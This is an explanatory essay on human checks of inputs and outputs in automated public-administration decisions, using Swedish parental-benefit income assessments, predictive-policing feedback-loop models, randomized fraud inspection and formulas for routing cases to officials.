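# Human Control of Inputs and Outputs in Automated Administrative Decisions

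## Administrative decisions made jointly by software and officials

An administrative decision is a public authority's decision on the rights or duties of a particular person or firm, such as granting a benefit or assessing a tax. Software now makes many of these decisions alone. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), 13 Swedish agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software completed 121 million of them without an official. Another 16 million went through the same automated processes, but an official did part of the work.

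In a hybrid arrangement, software handles most of the decision-making volume and officials check its inputs, its outputs or both. How much protection the officials add depends on when they step in and what information they can see at that stage.

### One claim, from application to payment

In Sweden, the amount of parental benefit a parent receives depends on their SGI, the Swedish abbreviation for the yearly income they can expect to earn from work. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency must determine this figure before it pays, and does so about nine million times a year across several benefits. *Fastställande av SGI* (2026), a report by Riksrevisionen, the Swedish national audit office, describes the process.

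The parent fills in a form, either confirming the income that the agency already holds or entering a new one. An official could do an input check at this point, which means verifying data before the software uses it or before its result affects anyone. The check is only as reliable as the second source used to verify the data. Swedish officials sometimes telephone claimants to check their annual working hours, another figure that the agency needs. Several officials told the auditors that the calls work badly because many claimants do not know their annual hours and have to ask their employer.

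The routing rule then determines which claims the software decides and which go to an official. In Sweden, the software first looks for an earlier SGI that still seems usable, and it makes about 7.5 million of the nine million decisions this way, with few checks. If a claimant has entered new details, the software can compare them with the monthly pay that employers report to the Swedish Tax Agency. It makes about 260,000 decisions a year from that comparison. Officials decide the remaining 1.25 million, roughly one in seven, including difficult ones such as whether the law lets a student or a parent on leave keep an earlier, higher SGI.

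Finnish authorities use other features to decide which cases go to officials. The national land survey's page *Automated decision-making* (Maanmittauslaitos) describes a rule that sends a case to an officer if it needs more information or if the decision is negative. The immigration service (Migri) states in *Automated decision* that a specialist will handle incomplete applications. Under the land survey's rule, software does not issue refusals. Neither rule would send a complete and approvable application to a person because it contained a wrong figure. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI for public services, notes more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

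In output review, an official examines the software's result before it reaches the claimant and has the power to change it. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) distinguishes automated decision-making, in which no officer approves the decision, from assisted work, in which the software prepares a draft that an officer verifies and finalises. If the officer departs from the software's recommendation, that is an override. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. Researchers have tested officials for this bias in experiments.

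Officials can still review cases after the agency has paid. The most thorough method is the random manual check, in which an official fully examines a randomly chosen case, regardless of the software's assessment. Random selection means that the check also covers cases nobody suspected. In April 2025, the Swedish agency's internal auditors looked for any follow-up that measured the risk of a wrong SGI in the 7.5 million decisions based on an earlier figure. They found none. The closest was a yearly control that the agency had dropped in 2014.

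The last stage is the appeal. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, labels each automated decision as such and attaches instructions for appealing. An official reviews the case on appeal only if the claimant suspects a mistake, and a parent who confirmed an outdated income herself has little reason to suspect one. However, Swedish officials told the auditors that such errors sometimes surface when a claimant asks for a decision to be reconsidered.

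### Written rules and learned models

The Swedish and Finnish examples use rule-based software, which applies conditions written by people rather than patterns learned from past cases. The 2020 Swedish audit found no decisions by AI at any of the 13 agencies, and as of October 2026 Kela still did not use machine learning in its automated decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) places the boundary of rule-based systems where the rules begin to come from data. Its example just beyond that boundary is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool uses logistic regression, a statistical formula whose weights in this case come from historical child welfare records.

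A wrong record makes the result unreliable whether the software uses a written rule or a learned formula. The rule compares the wrong income with the right threshold, and the formula multiplies the wrong figure by its weight. Neither calculation reveals the mistake unless someone has added a check against another source.

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's decisions shape the data used for its later decisions. Swedish SGI decisions have a mild feedback loop, since one decision supplies the income figure for the next and an error can follow the same person for years. But the rule doesn't change, and other people's claims are unaffected. When a model picks families for investigation, those families acquire longer records. If the model's owners retrain it on what the investigators wrote, the longer records change its weights, which are then used to score everyone. This second kind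 of loop occurs only if someone updates the system from its own results, so it doesn't arise with a written rule or with a learned model that nobody retrains.

General-purpose models make human review difficult in another way, because they can draft an entire assessment of a case. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because its output is a single score or category, and the reviewer only has to judge whether it makes sense in the wider context. When a model produces a fluent analysis like the one the reviewer would otherwise have written, checking it properly means redoing much of the work, so the model no longer saves effort.

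### Three kinds of bad data

Some data are wrong. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, imagines a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because someone entered the wrong age, an error that a person might spot from the applicant's photograph, which the software lacked. Riksrevisionen warned that income data from the Tax Agency may also be false, for example because of criminal schemes, and that the Social Insurance Agency takes little account of this.

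Other data were correct when recorded but later went out of date. When Swedish claimants supplied new income details, the SGI came within 5 percent of the auditors' own calculation in about four cases out of five. Accuracy fell as the record aged. Where the last SGI was at least three years old, the auditors found a systematic deviation in nearly 40 percent of cases. The SGI was too low in a clear majority of these, and the gap was mostly between 5 and 20 percent. The software triggers a new examination only after five years. The deviation affects about 40,000 of 7.5 million decisions a year, and most of the people affected are underpaid. The problem is not limited to SGI. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ineffective processing of changed circumstances in the social insurance system* (2026) attributes a large proportion of incorrect social insurance payments to changes that people did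 not report or that agencies did not process in time.

The third kind, and the hardest to see, is data that are correct and current but used for a purpose they do not fit. SGI is a forecast of yearly income, and one month's pay can be a poor guide to it for anyone with hourly wages or variable supplements, even if the employer reported that month exactly. The problem is more acute for part-time employees on parental or sick leave. They truthfully report a low present income, but the law may entitle them to keep the earlier, higher SGI. The auditors found clear signs that the agency often misses this, in just over 2,000 decisions a year. Rystrøm and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a rule refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months and so excludes women on maternity leave. Their months out of work are counted correctly but misinterpreted.

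These kinds of error need different checks. Comparing an entry with an independent source can show that it is wrong, and checking its date stamp can show that it is out of date. A misapplied record passes both checks, so someone has to consider the purpose of the rule to catch it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control usually centre on two loosely used phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system decides by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override the decision. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. For example, a computer that acts once an official approves has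 a gate, while one that acts unless an official objects within ten minutes has a switch, even if the two screens look nearly alike.

An official who must sign a decision is in the loop, even if signing has become routine, and so is the PRH officer who finalises a draft. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight into three types by timing. An official may watch decisions and intervene before they take effect, review finished decisions and correct the system for the future, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. Random manual checks of paid claims are reviews of finished decisions, so they can improve later decisions but come too late to stop the one being checked. Kela's arrangement for student aid fits neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" well. Software may issue a proposed decision that becomes final unless the student asks for a review, so the student, rather than an official,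 can keep it from becoming final.

Both phrases describe a person's power over the decision but don't indicate whether anyone has looked at the data. Baum and Laux mention input validation once, as one of several jobs a person in the loop might have. Their definition covers both an official who verifies every income figure and one who presses "approve" without opening the file.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a rule-based tool that a Dutch municipality uses to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. A caseworker makes the final decision. In workshops with municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations, one ombudsman employee suggested that the government registers behind the tool might hold outdated details about a citizen. The researchers developed this into a hypothetical failure in which the human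 check takes place as designed, but the caseworker trusts the tool because it "implements the law", misses the outdated record and refuses someone who qualifies.

Better routing of cases to officials can close part of this gap. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, proposes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declares. This would help with many wrong entries, but not with that of the Swedish parent who confirms an old figure, because her answer matches the agency's record. To detect her error, the software would also have to consult a newer source.

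### The idea's origin in control rooms

The idea of a person supervising an automatic process comes from engineering. Rahwan quotes a definition of "human supervisory control" by Sheridan, a researcher in that field, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, recall that the expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s were designed to minimise human intervention, and that opinion moved towards combining people and software only by the mid-2010s, after some conspicuous failures.

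Bainbridge (1983) had made the main objection three decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice when the situation is abnormal and demands more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

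Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer applies them faster and with more factors than a person can follow, so the person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer is used because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should decide what is acceptable.

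Some of what applies to control rooms applies poorly to benefit offices. The half-hour limit concerns staring at displays, whereas an official with a file can usually take an hour over it, telephone someone or leave it until the next day. The loss of practice does apply, as does the problem of judging a result by whether it looks acceptable, since a benefit calculated from a three-year-old income looks ordinary.

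### The case for the hybrid and the doubt about it

One argument for sharing the work between software and officials is volume, since no agency could employ enough officials to examine nine million individual income assessments closely each year. Another is consistency. The Swedish National Audit Office found in 2020 that automation put every case through the same automatic controls and gave people faster decisions without raising administrative costs, though it could attribute an actual fall in costs to automation only for parental benefit. Agencies also say that the software frees officials for the cases that need them. Kela describes moving resources to advice and support, and Migri describes giving specialists more time for other applications. These are statements of intent, and the Swedish auditors found that agencies had not always checked whether automation had the effects they wanted.

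The official's role in a joint decision may be mainly a formality. EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes while in effect accepting the system's output. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), where regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, an organisation gains by announcing a human in the loop without saying what that person does. Working conditions can also lead officials to accept the system's output. In the Dutch study, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation observed that the city's public register of algorithms stresses the caseworker's final say but cannot show the conditions under which the caseworker decides. A caseworker short of time may find it easier to agree with Avola than to write a justification for disagreeing, which quality-assurance staff then check.

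Officials also make mistakes in the unusual cases that are sent to them. When the Swedish agency reviewed 300 cases about protected income for unemployed people, which the routing rule reserves for officials because they are difficult, it found that the rules had been applied incorrectly in 39 percent of them. In May 2024 the agency added an automatic warning for incomes that look implausibly high for the stated working hours. Riksrevisionen reports that in many cases the officials handling the claims did not notice the warning.

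## How automated selection distorts the records it learns from

An agency learns that a claim was wrong only if someone examines it. When officials examine only the claims that a model flags, the agency collects outcomes only for those claims. An unexamined wrong claim looks the same in the records as a correct one. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) mentions them among the practical constraints on fraud detection. If a model overlooks some type of error, officials never examine those claims, the records contain no identified examples of the error, and the next version of the model can't learn from them to flag it.

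The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this kind from 2017 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to reporting carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. According to the public register entry, Municipality of Rotterdam's *reexamining benefit recipients*, the city rebuilt the model every year to include the latest results. Some of the people investigated were selected by other methods, so the records did not come from the model's choices alone. Rotterdam stopped using the model at the beginning of 2022.

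### The urn model

How far can such a loop go? Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, answer this for a deliberately simple case. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the numbers of balls stand for the crime on record in each area. Every day follows the same update rule:

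1. The force draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the force returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. If not, it only returns the ball.

The share of red balls is therefore both the police force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of policing to match its share of crime.

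Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the visits. The share of red balls in the urn eventually settles, but at a random value instead of one half. That value follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose shape is set by the starting numbers of red and black balls. The crime rate affects only how quickly the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the final share will usually lie within about five points of 60 percent, however long the officer patrols.

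Now let the true rates be 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. With *a* red balls and *b* black balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is red is

10*a* / (10*a* + 11*b*).

The share of new balls that are red is always slightly below red's present share of the urn. When red holds half the urn, 47.6 percent of new balls are red, and when red holds 90 percent, 89.1 percent are. Each addition therefore lowers red's share slightly on average, and this continues until the share reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that all attention ends on B, although the correct split would have been 47.6 to 52.4.

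The proof describes the limit, which is extremely remote when the rates are this close. The update rule implies that, starting from one ball of each colour, A's share would typically fall to a tenth only after more than 30 billion recorded crimes. Over any period that matters to an agency, the starting counts and early luck would decide the split, much as they do when the rates are equal. Larger differences between the rates shift the split faster. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and removed old balls at random to imitate software that trains on recent data. In proportion to its crime, the busier area should have received 56.7 percent of the policing, but its share converged on 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

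### What drives the result, and how much of it applies to benefits

The urn model involves no prejudice or carelessness. The officer discovers crime at exactly the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues call a generous assumption. The distortion comes from three other assumptions: the record determines where the officer goes, crimes are added to it only where the officer has been, and the force counts crimes but not visits. If the force also recorded visits that found no crime, it could divide crimes by visits and, given enough visits to both areas, see that the rates were 10 and 11 percent. The model also keeps crime rates fixed, so patrols have no deterrent effect.

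Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran a less stylised simulation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, covering 300 days and using real crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol, a predictive policing system, with older "hot spot" methods that send officers where past crimes were densest. PredPol's distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became less even over time in all eight settings. One hot-spot method showed the same trend in six settings and another in three, so an agency does not avoid the feedback loop by using simple statistics. The bias could subside when new reports drew officers to another part of the city, and then grow again. Its direction also depended on the records. PredPol tended towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults and, in most settings, towards White ones when trained on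 all crimes.

One can apply the urn model to benefits by replacing the two areas with two groups of claims, the officer with an investigator, and each ball with a confirmed error. This is an inference, since Ensign and colleagues name hiring, lending and predictions of reoffending as related cases but do not discuss benefits. Unlike the urn, a benefits model typically scores individuals on many characteristics at once; Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's used 315 inputs. A finding about one person could therefore change the scores of many others who shared some traits. An agency can also train its model on investigations that found nothing wrong, which the urn model leaves out. Given these differences, the prediction that all attention ends on one group does not fully apply to benefits, but the records still depend on where officials have looked.

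### Reports from outside the loop

Residents also report crime to the police, and these reports come from both areas wherever the officer is. In the urn model, the reports add balls of both colours every day, so neither colour vanishes. When Ensign and colleagues included these reports, the urn settled on a mixture instead of filling almost entirely with one colour.

The mixture is still wrong in most cases, because the officer's discoveries come only from the area visited. Suppose the true rates are 10 percent in A and 30 percent in B, and the force gives reports and discoveries equal weight. A has a quarter of the crime but, by Ensign and colleagues' formula, gets only 17.7 percent of the policing. With rates of 10 and 11 percent the error is much smaller, and A gets 46.4 percent of the policing instead of 47.6. The error disappears if the two rates are equal or if the force ignores the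 officer's discoveries. In simulations with PredPol itself, even a large number of reports did not remove the problem.

These calculations assume that reported crime is proportional to actual crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this, including that trust in public institutions and access to ways of reporting vary between districts. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only victims' reports. The simulation predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

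Tip-offs give benefit agencies a similar outside source. Schofield (2025), the top official at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), explains in a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that any member of the public may use a form to report suspected benefit fraud. These reports do not depend on the agency's model, but people with suspicious neighbours are more likely to be reported. Income data from employers are less affected by this problem, though they cover only what employers know.

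### Correcting for uneven inspection

Ensign and colleagues leave the prediction software as it is and change the data that go into it. After the officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball from the urn and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first. If the true crime rates are equal but the officer goes to A on 90 percent of days and to B on 10 percent, about 90 of every 100 crimes found will be in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps roughly 9 crimes from each area, which restores the correct balance. In general, the chance of recording a crime in A is A's share of the urn, times A's crime rate, times B's share. The chance for B is the same product with B's crime rate in place of A's. Because both products contain the same two shares, the balance of recorded crimes depends only on the crime rates.

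They applied the same filter to PredPol's training data and ran 300 simulations of one year each. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right split. With it, they fluctuated around the right split, though still with considerable noise. Where the data also include residents' reports, the filter must not be applied to those reports, because the officer's movements did not produce them.

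The filter wastes information by discarding 82 of the 100 crimes in the example. An agency can instead keep every finding and give each a weight of one divided by the chance of inspection. Ensign and colleagues point out that their filter is a variant of this method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

Suppose two groups of benefit claims, A and B, each contain 1,000 claims, 10 percent of which are wrong. The agency's model gives group A a higher risk score, so officials inspect 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, picking at random within each group.

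| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 100 | 100 |
| Inspection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong claims found | 80 | 20 |
| Found ÷ inspection rate | 100 | 100 |

The raw findings contain 80 errors from group A and 20 from group B, so A appears to have four times as many. Dividing each count by the group's inspection rate, 80% for A and 20% for B, gives 100 errors in each group. This counts each error found in A as 1.25 errors and each error found in B as five.

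This method works only if the agency knows its inspection rates and none of them is zero. If officials never open a claim from group B, they have no errors to divide. Officials must also choose claims at random within each group. If they had picked the 200 most suspicious claims in B and found 60 errors, the same division would have given an estimate of 300. Chance also affects the estimates, more so when officials inspect fewer claims. In this example, it would typically shift the estimate by about 19 for group B and about 5 for group A.

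Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured this effect using real returns from the US tax authority, the IRS. Their algorithms picked 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. The "greedy" method, which always chose the returns with the largest predicted underpayment, recovered $43.6 million, the most of any method, so learning from its own selections did not ruin its choices. However, the algorithms had a favourable start because their first two years of audits were random. The greedy method also misjudged the average underpayment among all taxpayers by 16.4 percent. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut that error to 6.1 percent. Another method, which selected returns with known probabilities and weighted the results accordingly, cut it to 0.4 percent. It recovered $41.5 million,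 which was within the margin of error of the greedy method's revenue. But its individual estimates varied more than three times as widely as the greedy method's, so an agency that relied on one year's figure could still be far off.

### Choosing partly at random

An agency that always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent gives some kinds of claim no chance of inspection, and weighting the records cannot correct for this. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study this practice among insurers. In their model, the insurer multiplies each characteristic of a claim by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. It revises the weights after each investigation. A selection strategy is consistent if the insurer's beliefs about the weights eventually concentrate on the true values.

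Their main simulation gave each claim two characteristics, each measured from 0 to 1, with true weights of 1 and 1. The insurer started with estimates of 2 and 1 and carried out 1,000 investigations. When it always picked the claim most likely to be fraudulent, it chose the same kind every time, with both characteristics at their maximum. The insurer could learn the sum of the two weights from these claims but not the individual weights, because 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1. Over 50 runs, the estimates settled around wrong values, and more investigations of the same kind would not have corrected them.

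The insurer can instead choose claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud, so that a claim at 60 percent is three times as likely to be chosen as one at 20 percent. When the insurer did this, it saw a variety of claims, and its estimates settled around the true weights.

Revelas and colleagues show only by simulation that the likeliest-first strategy fails and the randomised one succeeds. They prove that if the choice of the next claim depends only on what the insurer has already observed, the insurer can update its weights with the ordinary formulas, as though it had picked claims at random. They also prove that a strategy is consistent whenever the complete series of observations is enough to determine the true weights. They conjecture that a strategy meets this condition if the claims it investigates keep varying enough in their characteristics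 (formally, if the average of a certain matrix built from them approaches a fixed, invertible limit). They leave a proof for the randomised strategy to future work, and note that a comparison on real data would need claims investigated at random.

The first of those proofs helps to separate two faults, bias and too little variety in the data. Uneven inspection need not bias a model that compares fraudulent with honest claims among those investigated, because this comparison avoids the error in the urn example of treating a count as a rate. The investigated claims may still vary too little for the model to learn from. The proof also requires that the recorded characteristics capture what matters. If officials pick claims on a hunch from something in the file that the model doesn't receive, the investigated claims may differ from others with the same recorded characteristics, and in that case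 the ordinary formulas no longer give the right answer.

Some ways of randomizing also work better than others. Revelas and colleagues compared their strategy with Thompson sampling, a standard technique that divides claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group and investigates the group with the highest draw. Thompson sampling estimated the high fraud rates well early on, but its estimates of the low ones were still poor after 1,000 investigations because it seldom selected those groups.

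### What officials can change

The feedback loop in the urn model occurs even though the officer makes no mistakes. Similarly, an official who reviews flagged claims with perfect accuracy does not stop the loop. She may protect the claimants whose files she opens, but her decisions add no information about the claims the model did not flag. If she approves the flags without checking the files, the model's guesses enter the records as findings.

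Cases that reach officials independently of the score help fill the gaps in the records. DWP uses a model to flag risky requests for advances, which new claimants can receive before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP explains that it also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, to detect missed fraud and guard against confirmation bias. DWP's official record of the tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, adds that the official sees no risk rating and doesn't know that the model made the referral.

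Random cases break the feedback loop only if their results are added to the training data. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests for advances but withholds its description of the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the random cases. The department also has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, and Schofield told Parliament that it therefore cannot say exactly what proportion of requests are fraudulent. The IRS, by contrast, trains one of its risk formulas on the results of random audits and excludes those of targeted audits.

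Reviewing flagged cases can show that a model flags some people too often. In DWP's figures for 2024–25, the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as from someone aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's flagged requests only 58% as often. DWP decided to retrain the model partly because of such mismatches. Comparing flagged requests could not have shown that the model flags a group too rarely.

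That comparison treats the officials' decisions as the truth. DWP counts a referral as correct if an official then refuses the payment. If officials were more willing to refuse people of a certain age, the model would appear to be right about that age group, and retraining it on the refusals would build the officials' bias into it. Weighting does not remove this bias. Suppose officials in the earlier example expect trouble in group A and record 15 percent of its inspected claims as wrong when only 10 percent are. They report 120 errors, and dividing by the inspection rate gives an estimate of 150 instead of the true 100.

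Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more vigilant when they enter an area with a high predicted risk, an effect their own simulation leaves out. They also describe an experiment by Brantingham in which adding 10 percent more crimes to the records noticeably shifted a policing model's parameters. Hiding the score from officials, as DWP does, removes one source of expectations about what they will find, but it does not address prejudices they already hold.

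When an appeal overturns a finding of fraud, correcting the training record keeps the next version of the model from learning the error. If the agency only pays the claimant what it owes, the false finding stays in the data. Corrected labels do not show whether unexamined claims were fraudulent, so the agency still needs independently chosen cases.

Officials' judgements can also enter the data before anyone has established an error. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, its pilot model for welfare applications, Smart Check, learned from historical data which applications "required further investigation". If that label reflects what officials once chose to investigate, the model will reproduce their choices, whether or not those applicants were ineligible. In Rotterdam, some of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments of the recipient. A caseworker's poor impression could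 therefore contribute to an investigation, and the result was added to the data for the following year's model.

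## How much error input checks and output reviews can remove

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, and 2,000 of them (2 percent) rest on a wrong record. An input check that finds 60 percent of the wrong records leaves 800. An official then reviews every result. If she has information that the input check did not use and finds half of the 800 errors, 400 remain. If she sees only the same wrong record and finds 10 percent of the 800, 720 remain.

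These percentages are assumptions, but the calculation works the same way with any others:

errors left = claims × share wrong × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

Here *d*₁ is the share of wrong records that the input check finds, and *d*₂ is the share of the errors it missed that the reviewer finds. The reviewer's rate, *d*₂, may differ greatly from the share she would find working alone. For example, a reviewer working alone might catch 60 percent of all wrong records. If her successes are unrelated to those of the input check, she finds 60 percent of the 800 it missed and leaves 320. If she consults the same source as the input check, she would catch the same 1,200 records and none of the 800.

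### Why the two checks need different information

*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, by Malmqvist and Barber (2026), describes an input check for British planning applications. Software reads each document and suggests its title, date and scale, and a planning officer compares the suggestions with the document before saving them. In a controlled trial, the median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds, and users accepted 92 percent of the suggestions. A high acceptance rate can mean accurate suggestions or inattentive checking. This comparison catches only errors the software made in reading the document, so even a careful officer would miss a wrong scale that the applicant had printed on the drawing.

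Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a system to check with schools whether they issued the letters of acceptance in study permit applications. The Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* gives the results for 841,403 applications since December 2023. The system confirmed 94.1 percent of the letters as genuine and flagged 12,131 for potential fraud. Schools had cancelled another 8,666. A cancelled letter may have been genuine when the school wrote it, so an officer could read it closely and find nothing wrong. Another 3.4 percent went to manual processing because of technical problems or because the school did not answer.

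The outside source can also be wrong. The Canada Border Services Agency matches records of people entering and leaving the country. Its briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), puts the automatic match rate at about 91 percent. Staff must reconcile the rest by hand and have a backlog, so a traveller who left on time can look like someone who overstayed. An official who finds that two sources disagree still has to find out which is right.

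A reviewer who makes the wrong choice turns a correct claim into an incorrect one. In the example, 99,200 claims are correct after the input check. A reviewer with independent information removes 400 errors, but if she wrongly changes 0.5 percent of the correct claims, she adds 496. A reviewer who sees only the same record removes 80 errors, so she does net harm if she wrongly changes one correct claim in a thousand, which adds about 99.

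### A formula for routing cases

Few agencies can review everything, so they need a routing rule. A simple one compares the expected cost of leaving the case to the software with the expected cost of giving it to an official. The case goes to an official when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*

where *p* is the software's chance of error, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, *c* is the cost of a review and *h* is the official's own chance of error. Dividing by *L* gives the threshold: *p* must exceed *c*/*L* + *h*. With a loss of 500, a review cost of 20 and an official error rate of 4 percent, the threshold is 8 percent. At that point the software's expected loss is 40, and so is the total for the official, 20 for her time and 20 for her mistakes.

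A larger loss lowers the threshold, but never below the official's own error rate. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold falls to 4.4 percent. If officials are wrong 10 percent of the time, the threshold in the original example rises to 14 percent.

The rule fails on bad data because the software estimates *p* from the record itself, where an outdated income still looks plausible. The software might put the chance of error at 1 percent, calculate an expected loss of 5 and finish the case, although the decision is certain to be wrong.

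This problem remains even if the software estimates its uncertainty accurately. If it could estimate that 800 of the 100,000 claims were wrong but not identify which ones, it would give each a 0.8 percent chance of error, far below the threshold, and send none to an official. That would even be the right decision on cost, because reviewing every claim would cost 2 million and, with an official who finds half the errors, prevent losses of only 200,000.

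The rule needs a sign of which records are doubtful, such as their age or a conflict between two sources. Suppose 2,000 of the claims rest on old records and 400 of those are wrong. Each has a 20 percent chance of error, so all 2,000 go to an official. Reviewing them costs 40,000, and finding half the errors saves 100,000.

The official's error rate also depends on what she can see. If 8 percent of a group of claims are wrong and she finds half of the errors, 4 percent remain wrong, the rate assumed in the formula. If she sees only the same wrong record the system used and finds a tenth of the errors, 7.2 percent remain wrong. The review then costs 20 and saves 4. At that detection rate, review saves more than it costs only when the chance of a wrong record is above 40 percent.

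### The limit set by staff time

At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 100,000 claims takes about 16,700 hours, a year's work for roughly ten officials. Reviewing 8 percent of them takes about 1,330 hours, less than a year's work for one official. This 8 percent is a share of the claims and is unrelated to the 8 percent risk threshold. The number of errors the shorter review removes depends on how many of the 800 wrong claims are among the 8,000 that officials review.

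| Output review after the input check | Hours | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 |
| All claims, same record | 16,700 | 720 |
| All claims, independent information | 16,700 | 400 |
| 8% of claims, routing no better than chance, independent information | 1,330 | 768 |
| 8% of claims, including half of the wrong ones, independent information | 1,330 | 600 |
| 8% of claims, including all of the wrong ones, independent information | 1,330 | 400 |

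Officials who check a twelfth of the claims against a second source can therefore remove more errors than officials who review every claim without a second source, if the routing sends them at least some of the doubtful records. If the routing does no better than chance, the smaller review removes almost no errors.

Officials may spend less than ten minutes on each review. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. At that rate, reviewing all 100,000 claims would take only about 3,300 hours, but an official probably couldn't telephone an employer or consult another register in two minutes.

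If more cases exceed the threshold than officials can handle, the agency has to raise the threshold or let flagged cases wait. For example, in 2023 and 2024, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) identified 153,324 international students as possibly breaking the conditions of their permits, but it had funding for only 2,000 investigations a year. The Auditor General of Canada found that IRCC launched 4,057 investigations and completed 3,105. In more than half of the completed investigations, the student did not reply. Investigators confirmed that 50 students were non-compliant and 1,401 were still studying.

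### Software that learns when to pass a case on

The formula uses one error rate for all officials and all cases, but an official may be good at judging an unfamiliar birth certificate and poor at adding up irregular wages. Learned deferral replaces the fixed rate with an estimate for each case. Developers train the software on past cases that include both the correct answer and the official's answer, and it learns which cases to decide and which to hand over to the official.

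*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and others in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. A 2022 variant leaves an existing model unchanged and learns only when to use its predictions and when to defer. An agency could add this to software it already owns.

Most of this research still pairs one model with one person and learns the rule from stored data, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out. Its own method learns what each person or model is good at as cases arrive, and keeps their workloads within long-run limits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the cost of passing on a case depends on how busy the experts are, so *c* in the formula would rise with the queue. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with several experts under a budget, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with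 experts who change over time.

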